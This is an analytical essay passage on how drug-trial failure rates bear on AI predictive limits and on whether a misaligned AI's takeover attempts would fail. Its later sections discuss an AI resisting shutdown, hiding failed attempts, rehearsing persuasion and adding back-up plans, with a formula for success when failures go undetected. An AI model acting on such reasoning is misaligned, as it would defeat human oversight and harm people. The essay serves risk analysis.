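Even a perfect virtual cell would only reproduce a laboratory experiment on cells. How much that helps patients depends on the predictive validity of the experiment. Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with how real cells respond, and the cells' responses have a correlation of 0.4 with how patients do. If the model's errors are unrelated to the patients' results, then:

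correlation between prediction and patient = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

A perfect model would raise this to 0.4, the same as testing the drug in real cells.

Virtual tests could still be better because they cost less, so researchers can screen more compounds. Under the report's earlier selection model, choosing the best of 100 compounds in real cells gives an expected value of 0.4 × 2.51 = 1.00. Choosing the best of 10,000 with the virtual cell gives 0.24 × 3.85 = 0.92, and choosing the best of a million gives 1.17. A virtual cell could also be more informative than an ordinary laboratory test if it predicted well for cells that researchers cannot grow, such as rare types or diseased cells that change outside the body. Arc Institute has this use in mind, but such predictions are also the hardest to check.

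Turning down a gene differs somewhat from giving a drug. A drug usually blocks a protein the cell has already made, often incompletely, and may act on other proteins too. *PertReason* (2026), a test of whether models can reason about perturbations, therefore includes cases where a model must apply what it learned from genetic changes to chemical ones. The researchers found that training a model to explain the mechanism reduced its errors in these cases.

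The drug then has to work in a whole body. With a good virtual adrenal cell, Pfizer might have predicted that torcetrapib would raise levels of the hormone aldosterone. But the virtual cell could not have shown whether raising HDL cholesterol prevents heart attacks, which depends on the blood, the liver and the artery walls over many years. Pelacarsen lowered its target as planned and its trial still failed, so even correctly predicting every step up to the drug's effect on its target would not have been enough to predict the trial's result.

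Researchers also get far less feedback from patients than from cells. State was trained on data from over 100 million perturbed cells, whereas Chancellor's data for the whole industry covered only about 11,000 drug programmes in ten years. Results from patients also come slowly, and Shaywitz notes that more computing power cannot make a brain disease progress faster.

Some researchers try to avoid simulating the cell's response. ekernf01's *Virtual Cell literature dump* describes work at the company Noetik on using cell models to identify which patients are likely to respond to a drug. This could be easier than designing a new treatment, because the drug already exists and some patients have taken it. It could also matter a lot, because trials that select patients by a biomarker succeed much more often in phase II. But researchers still need results from treated patients to tell whether the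 model has sorted them correctly.

### Predicting trial results directly

Another approach is to train an AI on past trials to predict which new ones will succeed. *Prediction of Clinical Trials Outcomes Based on Target Choice and Clinical Trial Design with Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence* (Aliper et al., 2023) describes one such system, inClinico, from Insilico Medicine, the company behind rentosertib. It combines data on gene activity, published text, the trial's design and the molecule's properties to predict whether a drug will move from phase II to phase III.

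In a test on past trials meant to imitate real forecasting, inClinico gave a randomly chosen successful drug a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 88% of the time. The company behind it also published some predictions in advance, and 79% of those it could check were correct.

Insilico's 79% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because most drugs fail in phase II. At the industry's 2011–2020 rates, always predicting failure would be right 71% of the time. This comparison is rough, since Insilico chose which trials to forecast, and those trials may have succeeded more often than usual. It would take about 240 forecasts to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 79% from one of 71%.

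An AI could also forecast trial results well without knowing much about how a drug works. It could improve on the industry average by learning which diseases and which kinds of company have the best records, yet be unable to predict which of two new kidney drugs will work. To test whether it can predict this, researchers would have to compare its forecasts for drugs that target the same disease, are at the same stage and have similar sponsors.

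In tests on past trials, the answers may also have leaked into the training data. For example, the internet text used to train language models includes reports that torcetrapib failed. Removing the drug's name would not help much, because few other drugs raised HDL cholesterol by blocking CETP and went into a trial of 15,067 people. Some leaks are harder to notice. A company may update a trial's public record after seeing the result, or other companies may pursue the same target because the first drug succeeded. If researchers split past trials at random, they may train the AI on one trial of a drug and test it on another.

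A forecasting contest between an AI and human experts would avoid these leaks if the researchers publish every forecast before the trial results come out and nobody can later remove the wrong ones. The contest could take less time than developing a new drug, because many phase II trials are already under way and will have results within a year or two.

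## Could a much better reasoner do without the experiments?

A much better reasoner could probably skip many of the experiments drug developers now run, but not all of them. We can't infer how many from the record of today's AI, because its errors may come from weak reasoning as well as from missing data. The debate therefore depends largely on arguments about what any mind could learn from a given set of observations.

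### Getting more from each observation

The best-known argument that better minds need less data is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is as gifted as Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that lines up only when seen from Earth. The flickering stops after about seven weeks, by which time people have recorded 4,194,304 bits.

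People work out that the bits form a grid, and after some years two theories remain. The grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. People eventually work out most of the senders' physics. After reading a few of the senders' scientific papers, they learn more from the experiments in them than the senders did.

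Yudkowsky argues that real scientists waste most of the information in what they see. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame.

He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, but thinks it is far above human performance. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so twenty ideal bits could pick one explanation out of about a million (2<sup>20</sup>). At the industry's usual phase II success rate of 28.9%, learning only whether a drug passed provides about 0.87 bits. But a trial also produces many measurements of each patient, and a better reasoner might learn much more from those than the company does.

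However, thinking of the right theory is easier than knowing that it is right. Between the first and third frames of an ordinary video, an apple falls about 2 centimetres. Newton's and Einstein's theories disagree about that distance by roughly one part in a billion, or less than the width of an atom, so no webcam could detect the difference. Yudkowsky allows for this by saying that relativity might not be the leading hypothesis, but a drug developer has to bet on one hypothesis.

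Physics is also a favourable example because its laws are simple. Few simple laws fit even a small amount of data, so a good reasoner has some chance of guessing the right one. The body, by contrast, is full of evolutionary accidents, such as which of several similar enzymes the kidney uses. Koller told the cardiologist Eric Topol in an interview that biology is too complex for anyone to write a mathematical model of it from scratch. Yudkowsky himself says that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with, and that limit applies here.

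There is good evidence, though, that people miss things in data they already have. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. They still had to make it work in the laboratory, but somebody could have had the idea much sooner.

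In *How AI will accelerate biomedical research and discovery* (Lee, Koller and colleagues, 2025), Koller says that people choosing a target can typically keep three or four pieces of evidence in mind at once, and real experts perhaps six to eight, while machine learning can combine a few hundred. People would often overlook a good target if the evidence for it consisted of many weak hints.

### Computing the answer from physics

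Physicists already know the laws that govern the atoms in a kidney, so some people make the bolder argument that someone could, in principle, calculate what a drug will do there. On this view, experiments are mostly an easier substitute for computation, and a mind with enough computing power would need very few of them.

One difficulty is the amount of computation. A human cell contains very roughly 10<sup>14</sup> atoms, and a simulation that follows each atom has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10<sup>−15</sup> seconds). Simulating one cell for one day would therefore take:

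10<sup>14</sup> atoms × 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> steps = 8.64 × 10<sup>33</sup> updates

A computer making 10<sup>18</sup> updates a second would need about 270 million years. One a billion times faster would need about 100 days, but the body has tens of trillions of cells, and kidney scarring takes years.

A simulation would not have to include every atom, however. A commenter on the forum post *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* suggested that a superintelligence might simulate biology from first principles. The post's author objected that biology spans too many scales, from molecules to whole bodies and from femtoseconds to decades. The commenter replied that a superintelligence could start from atoms and use simpler models at each larger scale, as weather forecasters do.

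Intelligence can probably do more about this than about the other possible limits on prediction. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how its atoms move as it folds, and a much better reasoner might find many more such shortcuts. But a shortcut leaves out details, and someone has to know which ones don't matter. AlphaFold's developers could check its predictions against measured structures, while there is much less data for checking a prediction of how a drug will affect a scarred kidney over five years.

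The other difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. The laws of physics describe how a kidney changes from one moment to the next, but not what is in it. To start the simulation, someone would have to know which proteins a diseased kidney contains, how many of each there are and where they are. People have measured only some of this.

### Two models that fit the same data

The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, he argues that no mind could work out how the body functions just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. He compares biology with particle physics, where he says physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. Amodei uses the same example more cautiously. He says it isn't clear that superintelligent physicists would do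 drastically better with today's data, though they might get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Kelly asserts that the literature is not enough but doesn't really explain why. The best explanation is that two or more theories can fit all the available data equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination.

Suppose researchers have measured the enzyme in our kidney example in a million patients, along with the amount of scarring. They express both as standard deviations from the average and find a correlation of 0.6. One model says that the enzyme causes the scarring:

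scarring = 0.6 × enzyme + chance variation

Another says that an old injury, which nobody has measured, causes the scarring and also prompts the kidney to make the enzyme, which helps to dissolve scar tissue:

enzyme = 0.9 × injury + chance variation

scarring = 1.0 × injury − 0.3 × enzyme + chance variation

If the injury is also measured in standard deviations, the second model predicts a correlation of 1.0 × 0.9 − 0.3, which is again 0.6. With normal distributions and the right amounts of chance variation, the two models predict exactly the same data. But if the pill lowers the enzyme by one standard deviation, scarring falls by 0.6 under the first model and rises by 0.3 under the second.

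Measuring ten million more patients in the same way would not help. It would determine the 0.6 more precisely, but both models predict 0.6. A perfect reasoner weighs two theories by how well each predicted the data, so it would finish with the same odds between these models as it had at the start.

Those odds need not be even. The data on enzyme levels and scarring cannot separate the two models, but a better reasoner could gain a lot from other existing evidence. It might know from the enzyme's chemistry that the enzyme can cut the proteins in scar tissue, which would favour the second model. It might find a study of people who inherit a weak version of the enzyme. These people should have less scarring if the first model is right and more if the second is. Or it might notice that an old drug for another disease also blocks the enzyme, and look up what happened to the kidneys of patients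 who took it.

The answer to Kelly depends on how often existing records contain the deciding fact. Nobody knows, but Koller's experience is some evidence that they often don't. In *insitro Founder and CEO Daphne Koller at Semafor Tech* (2026), she said that for the vast majority of diseases "we have no idea where to intervene". Her company wanted to find targets for ALS, but no suitable dataset existed, so it made its own. In all, it has produced 22 billion cells to build a model of what causes disease. Koller made her name in machine learning, so she might be expected to know what better analysis could get from existing data, though she is judging by today's methods and a stronger reasoner might disagree.

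AI can learn about some things that nobody has measured, as AlphaFold's predictions for unmeasured proteins show. The difficulty is with facts that don't follow from anything measured so far. Transformer's claim that what nobody has measured cannot become training data is therefore too strong if it means that AI cannot learn about it.

### Fewer and better experiments

When existing data don't show which of two models is right, a good reasoner can still choose a cheap experiment that will. The two kidney models make such different predictions that a company might not need a trial in patients to find out. It could block the enzyme in slices of scarred human kidney and see whether the scar tissue grows or shrinks.

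Choosing experiments well matters more when there are many possible explanations. Suppose 1,000 explanations of a disease fit the data and exactly one is true. A laboratory that tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. If each experiment instead gives a reliable answer that rules out half of the remaining explanations, ten are enough, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Real results are noisy and often don't carry over from tissue to patients, so ten is too optimistic, but the saving could still be very large.

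Amodei bases much of his case on this kind of improvement. He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out and invents new ways to measure things, and he thinks people are wrong to see it only as a tool for analysing data. He estimates that major discoveries, usually new methods such as CRISPR, happen about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks a large number of AI geniuses could perhaps make such discoveries ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

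His main reason is that a small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. That is reasonable, although successful researchers also get more money, better equipment and better students. The factor of ten is a guess, as he says.

Amodei is an optimist, but he doesn't expect first attempts to work reliably. He is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because too many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new equipment. He expects some repetition to be unavoidable, because experiments teach things that nobody can deduce by logic. Even when he describes rapid progress in medicine, he allows "a few tries" for each drug.

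The commenter on the forum post about curing all diseases goes further and imagines trillions of experiments on tiny laboratory chips, along with tests on fish that develop cancer within weeks. These would produce data much faster than today's laboratories, but they would use substitutes for patients, and testing more compounds on a poor substitute helps much less than finding a better one. A superintelligence might build better substitutes, but it would then have to check their results against results in patients.

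### How much of the difficulty is chaos?

A chaotic system such as the atmosphere is hard to predict even for someone who knows exactly how it works. If an error in the starting measurements doubles every d seconds, a forecast stays useful for about:

d × log<sub>2</sub>(largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

Halving the starting error therefore adds only d seconds to the forecast, however good the forecaster is. Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos sets limits on some abilities that no amount of intelligence can overcome. They point out that detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days.

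*Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, a blog post by Chaotropy, uses a real double pendulum, a rod hanging from the end of another rod, to separate prediction errors caused by chaos from those caused by ignorance. Chaotropy fitted the standard equations of motion to 16 of the runs that researchers at IBM had filmed. In five other runs, the equations predicted the position of the tip to within a tenth of the pendulum's total length for a median of 0.91 seconds. Chaotropy then simulated pairs of starting positions too close together for the camera to tell apart. The tips in these pairs stayed within a tenth of the pendulum's length of each other for 1.40 seconds.

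A perfect theory of this pendulum could therefore extend the forecast by about half a second. Extending it further would take a better camera, and Chaotropy estimates that each tenfold improvement in precision would add about one more second.

Chaos is probably a minor cause of failed drugs, though. A trial measures an average over hundreds or thousands of people, and averages can be predictable even when individual cases are not. Heninger and Johnson make this point about simple chaotic systems, but they add that in more complicated ones the averages may also shift unpredictably. The body keeps many things steady, including its temperature and the amount of salt in the blood, which should make a drug's average effect easier to predict. Chaos may matter more in cancer, where a chance mutation in one cell can make a tumour resistant to treatment.

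The people who expected pelacarsen to prevent heart attacks were wrong about the average result across 8,323 patients. A missing fact about the disease explains that kind of error better than chaos does.

| Limit | Example in kidney disease | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The data don't contain the fact | Nobody knows whether the enzyme causes scarring or dissolves it | A new measurement, or an old one that nobody has connected to the question |
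| The computation is too large | Following every atom in a cell | Faster computers and better shortcuts |
| Chaos | Predicting the day on which one patient's kidneys fail | More precise measurements, but only slightly |

### Choosing from 100 candidates

A simple example shows what perfect reasoning could and could not achieve if the evidence is limited. Suppose companies have 100 drug candidates. For 10 of them, the available evidence justifies a 40% chance of success. For the other 90, it justifies a chance of 6.7%. The expected number of successes is:

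10 × 0.40 + 90 × 0.067 = 4 + 6 = 10

If companies cannot tell the two groups apart and test all 100, about 10% succeed, which is close to the actual rate. A perfect reasoner could identify the best ten and test only those, raising the success rate to 40%.

| What the company tests | Candidates tested | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the candidates | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Ten chosen at random | 10 | 1 | 10% |
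| The ten with the best evidence | 10 | 4 | 40% |

This is a great improvement, since the reasoner gets four drugs instead of one from the same ten trials. But six of the trials still fail, and thinking harder doesn't help, because nothing in the evidence distinguishes the drugs that will work from those that won't.

The reasoner also misses about six successful drugs among the 90 candidates it never tests. Patients who need those drugs would not benefit from its higher success rate. To find all ten successful drugs, it would have to test all 100 candidates, and its success rate would then be 10%, the same as everyone else's. Its better reasoning would only help it choose the order in which to test them.

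New evidence could raise the 40% success rate. Suppose a laboratory test shows that five of the best ten candidates have a 70% chance of success and the other five have a 10% chance. The reasoner could run trials on only the first five and expect 70% of them to succeed. A clever reasoner might invent the laboratory test, but someone would still have to carry it out.

The weak point of the example is the 40%, which is an assumption about how much the existing evidence can reveal. Nobody has measured the real limit. Someone persuaded by *That Alien Message* would say that the evidence contains far more than people have noticed, and that a perfect reasoner could already sort the ten into near-certain successes and near-certain failures. The arithmetic can't refute this. But the example is already fairly generous to the reasoner compared with known evidence. Its best candidates are six times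 as likely to succeed as the rest, whereas genetic support raises the chance of reaching the market by a factor of about 2.6.

The example also treats the 100 candidates as fixed. A better reasoner could design new ones, and if it understood a disease well, most of its designs might be better than anything on the list. But for a disease that nobody understands, its designs would depend on the same uncertain models as the original 100.

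### Would better drugs make trials quick?

Amodei also argues that better drugs would need less testing. He says much of the delay in trials comes from measuring the effects of drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that extend life by a few months and have serious side effects. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He thinks even this was too slow, and that a very good drug might take about a year from start to finish.

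In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei again predicts that AI will produce drugs with larger effects, which need smaller trials. He says a candidate now typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests and dose-finding studies, so that companies can use the simulations as soon as they work.

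Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Even a company that is sure its drug works still has to recruit patients, ship the drug to hospitals and wait for the disease to progress. She was responding to an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in which she writes that Amodei speculated that trials would take one year. According to the transcript, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that figure, and Amodei said only that trials would become much faster, "but not infinitely fast". The mix-up doesn't affect her argument much, because the one-year figure does appear in Amodei's 2024 essay.

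The statistics partly support Amodei. Suppose that without treatment, 20% of patients with our kidney disease would lose their kidneys within three years. For an 80% chance of detecting a drug's benefit at the usual standard of evidence, each group in the trial needs about this many patients:

7.84 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

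Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the shares of untreated and treated patients who lose their kidneys. If the drug lowers the share from 20% to 16%, each group needs about 1,440 patients. If it lowers the share to 4%, about 61 are enough, so the trial can be roughly 24 times smaller.

The smaller trial would still last three years, but the company could instead use the large effect to shorten the trial. If it enrolled 1,440 patients in each group and kidney failures occurred at a steady rate, it could detect the better drug's benefit after about two months. Teslo therefore goes too far when she treats a trial's length as largely independent of how good the drug is.

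However, this calculation assumes that the drug prevents kidney failure from the first day. A pill that slows scarring would probably do little for patients whose kidneys were already about to fail, so the benefit might take a year or more to appear. A two-month trial also couldn't show whether the benefit lasts or whether the drug causes slow harm. COVID vaccines were unusually easy to test because so many people were catching the virus that researchers could compare the groups within months. Teslo notes that proving a drug slows ageing would mean following many people for decades.

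Companies can shorten trials with a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as bone density that predicts how patients will fare later. Such endpoints also influence which diseases companies work on. According to a 2015 study of cancer research that Teslo cites, regulators accepted surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. AI could help to find new surrogates. But researchers spent 12 years getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials, and Teslo says the main obstacles were scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process. Intelligence helps with such problems only if companies and regulators cooperate.

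Teslo's more important objection here is that AI would have to predict trial results almost perfectly for trials to become a formality, and she thinks it can learn to do that only from trials in people. Amodei hopes that AI will get around this problem by developing laboratory models and simulations that predict human results more accurately. Such models would reduce the number of trials, but researchers could trust them only after comparing their predictions with results from patients.

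Teslo and Amodei disagree less in practice than the argument suggests. Transformer reports that Teslo wants more and faster early human trials, Amodei wants regulators to demand less of good drugs, and both want better endpoints. Neither expects a new drug to reach patients generally without any human trials.

### Why mathematics is different

AI succeeded early in mathematics and programming, where nobody has to collect new data to solve a problem. Chaotropy notes that in 2025 an AI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, under the same marking rules as the human contestants. Soon afterwards, a related model solved ten of the twelve problems at the world finals of a university programming contest, including one that none of the 139 human teams solved.

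A mathematician trying to prove a theorem doesn't need new facts about the world, because the proof follows from known axioms. The difficulty is finding it among an enormous number of possible arguments, so the main limits are computation and ingenuity. Koller made this distinction in 2025. She said that AI might already be able to make truly new discoveries in mathematics, because mathematics is "a construct of the human mind", but she thought that biology would need much more data first.

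Checking is also much easier in mathematics, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. An AI can try thousands of arguments, discard the ones that fail and publish the one that works, so its success doesn't mean its first attempt was right. A drug developer with thousands of ideas cannot check them all in patients.

Martin Borch Jensen, chief scientific officer of Gordian Biotechnology, told Transformer that AI will hit a bottleneck on questions that need data researchers cannot produce in large amounts. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, gives the example of primate lifespans, which nobody can measure quickly or in large numbers. He expects progress in biomedicine to depend on gathering the most useful observations as well as on cleverness.

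Both men are judging from research as they know it, which is limited evidence about what a much better reasoner could do. Such a reasoner could reject many of a laboratory's untested hypotheses because they conflict with published results. Someone would still have to run experiments to test those that fit everything already known, like the two models of the kidney enzyme.

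## Does the drug record show that an AI's first plans would fail?

The drug record is a good reason to expect a plan to fail if it depends on something people understand as poorly as a diseased kidney, but a much weaker reason to expect other plans to fail. An AI might be able to choose which kind of plan to attempt.

The argument is about a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want. Such an AI might try to gain control of money, computers or institutions, or to stop people from shutting it down. No AI has ever taken over a society, so its plan would be untested in the real world, like a drug that no patient has taken. If nine in ten drug candidates fail after years of careful work, the AI's early attempts should usually fail too. People would then notice, and could correct the AI or switch it off before it tried again.

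### The case that early attempts would fail

*Contra EY* uses the history of engineering to predict that an AI would take at least 30 years if it needed a new technology, because people would have to carry out its experiments. The Wright brothers needed 4 years to build an aeroplane that flew, and another 23 passed before anyone mass-produced one. mRNA vaccines took 36 years to get from the first laboratory version to mass production. Companies have moved much faster when they could build on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built a new fighter plane in 143 days during the Second World War, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus.

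These dates show how long inventions took, not how much trial and error they needed. The author counts 63 years between the first working submarine and the first to sink a warship, but a reader objected that for much of that time nobody was under pressure to go further. Another reader agreed that an AI would need trial and error but doubted that it would be as slow as people are. Some of the essay's details are also out of date. In 2022 the author pointed out that AlphaFold did not model a protein together with the drugs and other molecules that bind to it, but Isomorphic Labs' newer system does.

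*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* makes the narrower claim that no designer, however intelligent, could get nanobots, microscopic machines that could copy themselves, right without experiments. The author accepts that some new designs work the first time. An experienced engineer's new circuit board, for example, has a good chance of working because other people have already tested every chip on it. Nobody has tested the parts of a nanobot in this way, and the author thinks that knowing the laws of physics doesn't remove the need for tests. The author concludes that people could, with some care, study AIs far more capable than themselves for years before those AIs could manage without human help.

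Neither essay relies on drug trials. *Contra EY* comes closest by discussing vaccines, but it uses them to show how long development takes, not how often candidates fail. *Wizards and prophets of AI* appeals to the experience of human geniuses in general. Some critics of takeover scenarios mention in passing that new drugs take years to test. Neither side, therefore, seems to have examined the comparison with drug failures closely.

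### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky replied under *Making Nanobots* that this style of argument would have led to a wrong conclusion before. In 2008, he says, people told him that even a superintelligence was very unlikely to solve protein folding. AlphaFold later predicted the shapes of natural proteins without being anything like a superintelligence. His own, more modest claim had been that a superintelligence could choose proteins that fold especially predictably and build with those.

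This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a system's complexity settles the question, but a weaker one to the essay itself, because AlphaFold was trained on measured structures and no such measurements exist for nanobots. A reader added that AlphaFold's predictions are still uncertain for parts of some proteins, and that small errors would compound in a long design. But a designer who can choose which proteins to use can avoid the uncertain ones. Drug developers rarely have that freedom, since a company that wants to treat kidney scarring has to deal with whatever causes it.

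Yudkowsky's later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), explains why he thinks people will fail to make a superintelligence safe on their first attempt. One of its examples supports his critics equally well. NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer probe after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the physics, had experience of earlier probes and could test equipment on Earth, but they could not reproduce those 11 months on the ground. An AI's new plan might fail for the same reason.

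One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether the same difficulty would apply to an AI attempting a takeover. Another answered that in a war both sides get only one try, so the winner just has to make fewer serious mistakes than the loser. That seems right, and it differs from medicine, where a company has no opponent whose mistakes could help it succeed. How much this would help an AI depends on how well people defend themselves, and drug trials provide no evidence about that.

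### Where the comparison holds

A plan to take power from people is like a new drug in that nobody can fully test it before first trying it. An AI could simulate a government or a market, but the simulation would stand in for the real thing, as a mouse stands in for a patient. Neither the AI nor the drug's developers would know in advance which of the details missing from the substitute will matter.

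People may be harder to predict than a disease because they respond deliberately. Tumours become resistant to drugs through chance mutations, whereas a security team that notices something odd will look for the cause and warn others. The AI might also have to predict how other AIs would respond, and they could be as capable as it is.

The drug record also shows that experts can be confident about such a system and still be wrong. Phase III failures show this better than the overall failure rate does, because a company that pays for a large trial presumably expects it to succeed. About 42% of programmes failed phase III in 2011–2020. Pfizer had genetic, animal and human evidence in favour of torcetrapib, but patients who took it died at a higher rate than those who did not. An AI might well have less evidence about how a society would respond to its plan than Pfizer had about torcetrapib.

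### Where it breaks down

Drug companies accept a high failure rate partly because one success can pay for many failures. Suppose a programme costs $100 million and an approved drug is worth $2 billion. The company breaks even if 1 programme in 20 succeeds, so it should start any programme with better odds than that. An AI that expects to be shut down after one failure has no such incentive to accept low odds. If it can wait for a plan with a 90% chance of success, it should, and its plans would then fail much less often than drugs do.

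It may not be able to wait, though, because its developers may retrain or replace it, or a rival AI may act first. An AI in that position might gamble on a plan it expects to fail. It would also have to judge its chances correctly, which is hard for a plan nobody has tried.

A drug has to meet several conditions at once, and it fails if it misses any of them. Our kidney pill has to slow the scarring in patients of different ages and with different other illnesses, at a dose that seriously harms very few of them, and be good enough to compete with other treatments. Many harmful plans would have an easier goal, since disrupting a complicated system is usually easier than improving it.

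However, an AI with long-term aims can't simply cause damage. *Contra EY* points out that it would need electricity, computer chips and spare parts, which depend on the work of millions of people. Even a pencil takes loggers, miners, ships and factories in several countries. An AI that wants to survive would have to take control without breaking these supply chains, which is also a narrow goal. Only an AI that didn't mind being destroyed, or that already had machines to replace human workers, could ignore this constraint.

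The AI could also look for a plan made up of steps it understands well. Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability* that careful engineers succeed mainly because they attempt only projects simple enough to work. An aerospace engineer would refuse to design a virus that stops people ageing, for example, because nobody understands well enough how it would work. If the AI could find a plan that used only well-understood steps, the failure rate of new drugs would be a poor guide to its chances. Nobody knows whether such a plan exists for taking control of a society.

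Fallbacks would matter a lot in a long plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working, and fails if any step fails. Adding a back-up method for every step, also with a 90% chance, greatly improves the odds if the back-ups fail for different reasons from the original methods:

| Ten-step plan | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|
| No back-ups | 35% |
| A back-up for every step, failing for unrelated reasons | 90% |
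| A back-up for every step, but half of the failures have a cause that also defeats the back-up | 57% |

Back-ups can easily share a weakness, as AstraZeneca's near-identical molecules did.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* suggests another kind of fallback. A planner that can't tell which of its ten best guesses about the world is right could skip the tests and build something that works in all ten cases. Drug developers can rarely do this, because a patient who takes ten drugs also gets ten sets of side effects. But the method works only if one of the ten guesses is right, and torcetrapib's designers probably would not have included its effect on aldosterone among theirs.

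The most important difference is in how well an AI could rehearse. Drugs fail so often largely because the available tests have low predictive validity, and some other tests are much better:

| What the plan has to affect | Possible rehearsal | How closely the rehearsal resembles the real thing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a poorly understood disease | Tests in cells and mice | Often poorly |
| A spacecraft | Test chambers on Earth | Well, but with gaps |
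| Software | Runs on a copy of the same software | Very closely, if the copy is accurate |
| One person's opinion | Conversations with many other people | Fairly well |
| A government in a crisis | Simulations based on past crises | Probably poorly |

A programmer can test and correct a program thousands of times on a copy of the system it is meant for. Persuasion is harder to practise, but chatbots talk to enormous numbers of people, and an AI could learn from those conversations which arguments work. In the discussion of *Wizards and prophets of AI*, a commenter remarks that a professional's first game against you is not their first try at chess. Similarly, an AI's first attempt to persuade a particular official would not be its first attempt to persuade anyone. The commenter also says that the real world is messier than chess.

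A takeover would probably involve several of the things in the table, so the AI's weakest predictions would matter most. An AI could be extremely good with software and still badly misjudge how a government would respond after noticing a problem. The drug record is more relevant to predictions about governments than to predictions about software.

Every developer in the record was also human, and a much better reasoner might fail less often.

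### Rehearsals and second chances

People use "one shot" for two problems. A planner may have no chance to experiment before the real attempt, or it may have no second chance if the attempt fails. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, has accused Yudkowsky of often confusing the two, but Yudkowsky distinguishes them in the essay itself. NASA had many chances to test Mars Observer's equipment before launch but could not repair the probe afterwards.

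The tests drug companies run before human trials are often poor, but when a candidate fails, the company can usually try another. The drug record is therefore evidence about how often plans fail when they are poorly tested beforehand, but not about whether an AI would get a second chance.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a position from which an AI would succeed in disempowering everyone if it tried. The AI would still have to know that it was in that position, and the drug record is relevant to whether it would. An AI might be confident and wrong, as Pfizer was, or it might be strong enough to succeed but never try because it couldn't be sure.

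Carlsmith also describes ways people could lose control of AIs that involve no single plan. Several AIs might each take a little power without coordinating, until people had none left. People would have time to deal with one AI that escaped its developer's control if the next escaped six months later, but they might not if the gap were only a few days. The comparison with a drug candidate hardly applies here, because one AI's failure would not stop the others.

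### Would anyone notice a failure?

Clinical trials are designed to expose failures, many of which would otherwise go undetected. For example, torcetrapib's extra deaths were too rare for any one doctor to notice, and only a large trial with a comparison group revealed them.

Unlike a drug trial, a society has no comparison group to help reveal an AI's failed attempt. The attempt might have no effect at all, or it might look like a software fault, ordinary fraud or somebody's mistake. The AI could also try to hide what it had done, which a drug cannot do. Some attempts would still be obvious, especially those that needed many people's help or caused visible damage.

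AI companies also seem to spend a much smaller share of their money than drug companies on looking for problems. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* estimates that quality and safety measures make up 50–90% of the cost of developing a drug, but only a low single-digit percentage of spending at AI companies. The comparison is rough, because the drug figure includes all clinical trials, which also test whether the drug works. Drug companies also face more outside checks, because several independent organisations take part in developing each drug.

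A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of success, and that after a share q of the failures people notice and stop the AI for good. If the AI otherwise keeps trying:

chance of eventual success = p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × q]

| Share of failures after which people stop the AI | If each attempt has a 10% chance | If each attempt has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
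| 100% | 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 18% | 57% |
| 10% | 53% | 87% |

If nine in ten attempts failed, as with drugs, but people caught only one failure in ten, the AI would probably still succeed eventually. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that the AI would learn from its failures, as Rothstein's team did from BIIB078, or that people would become more watchful after a few strange incidents.

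### Failed attempts as warnings

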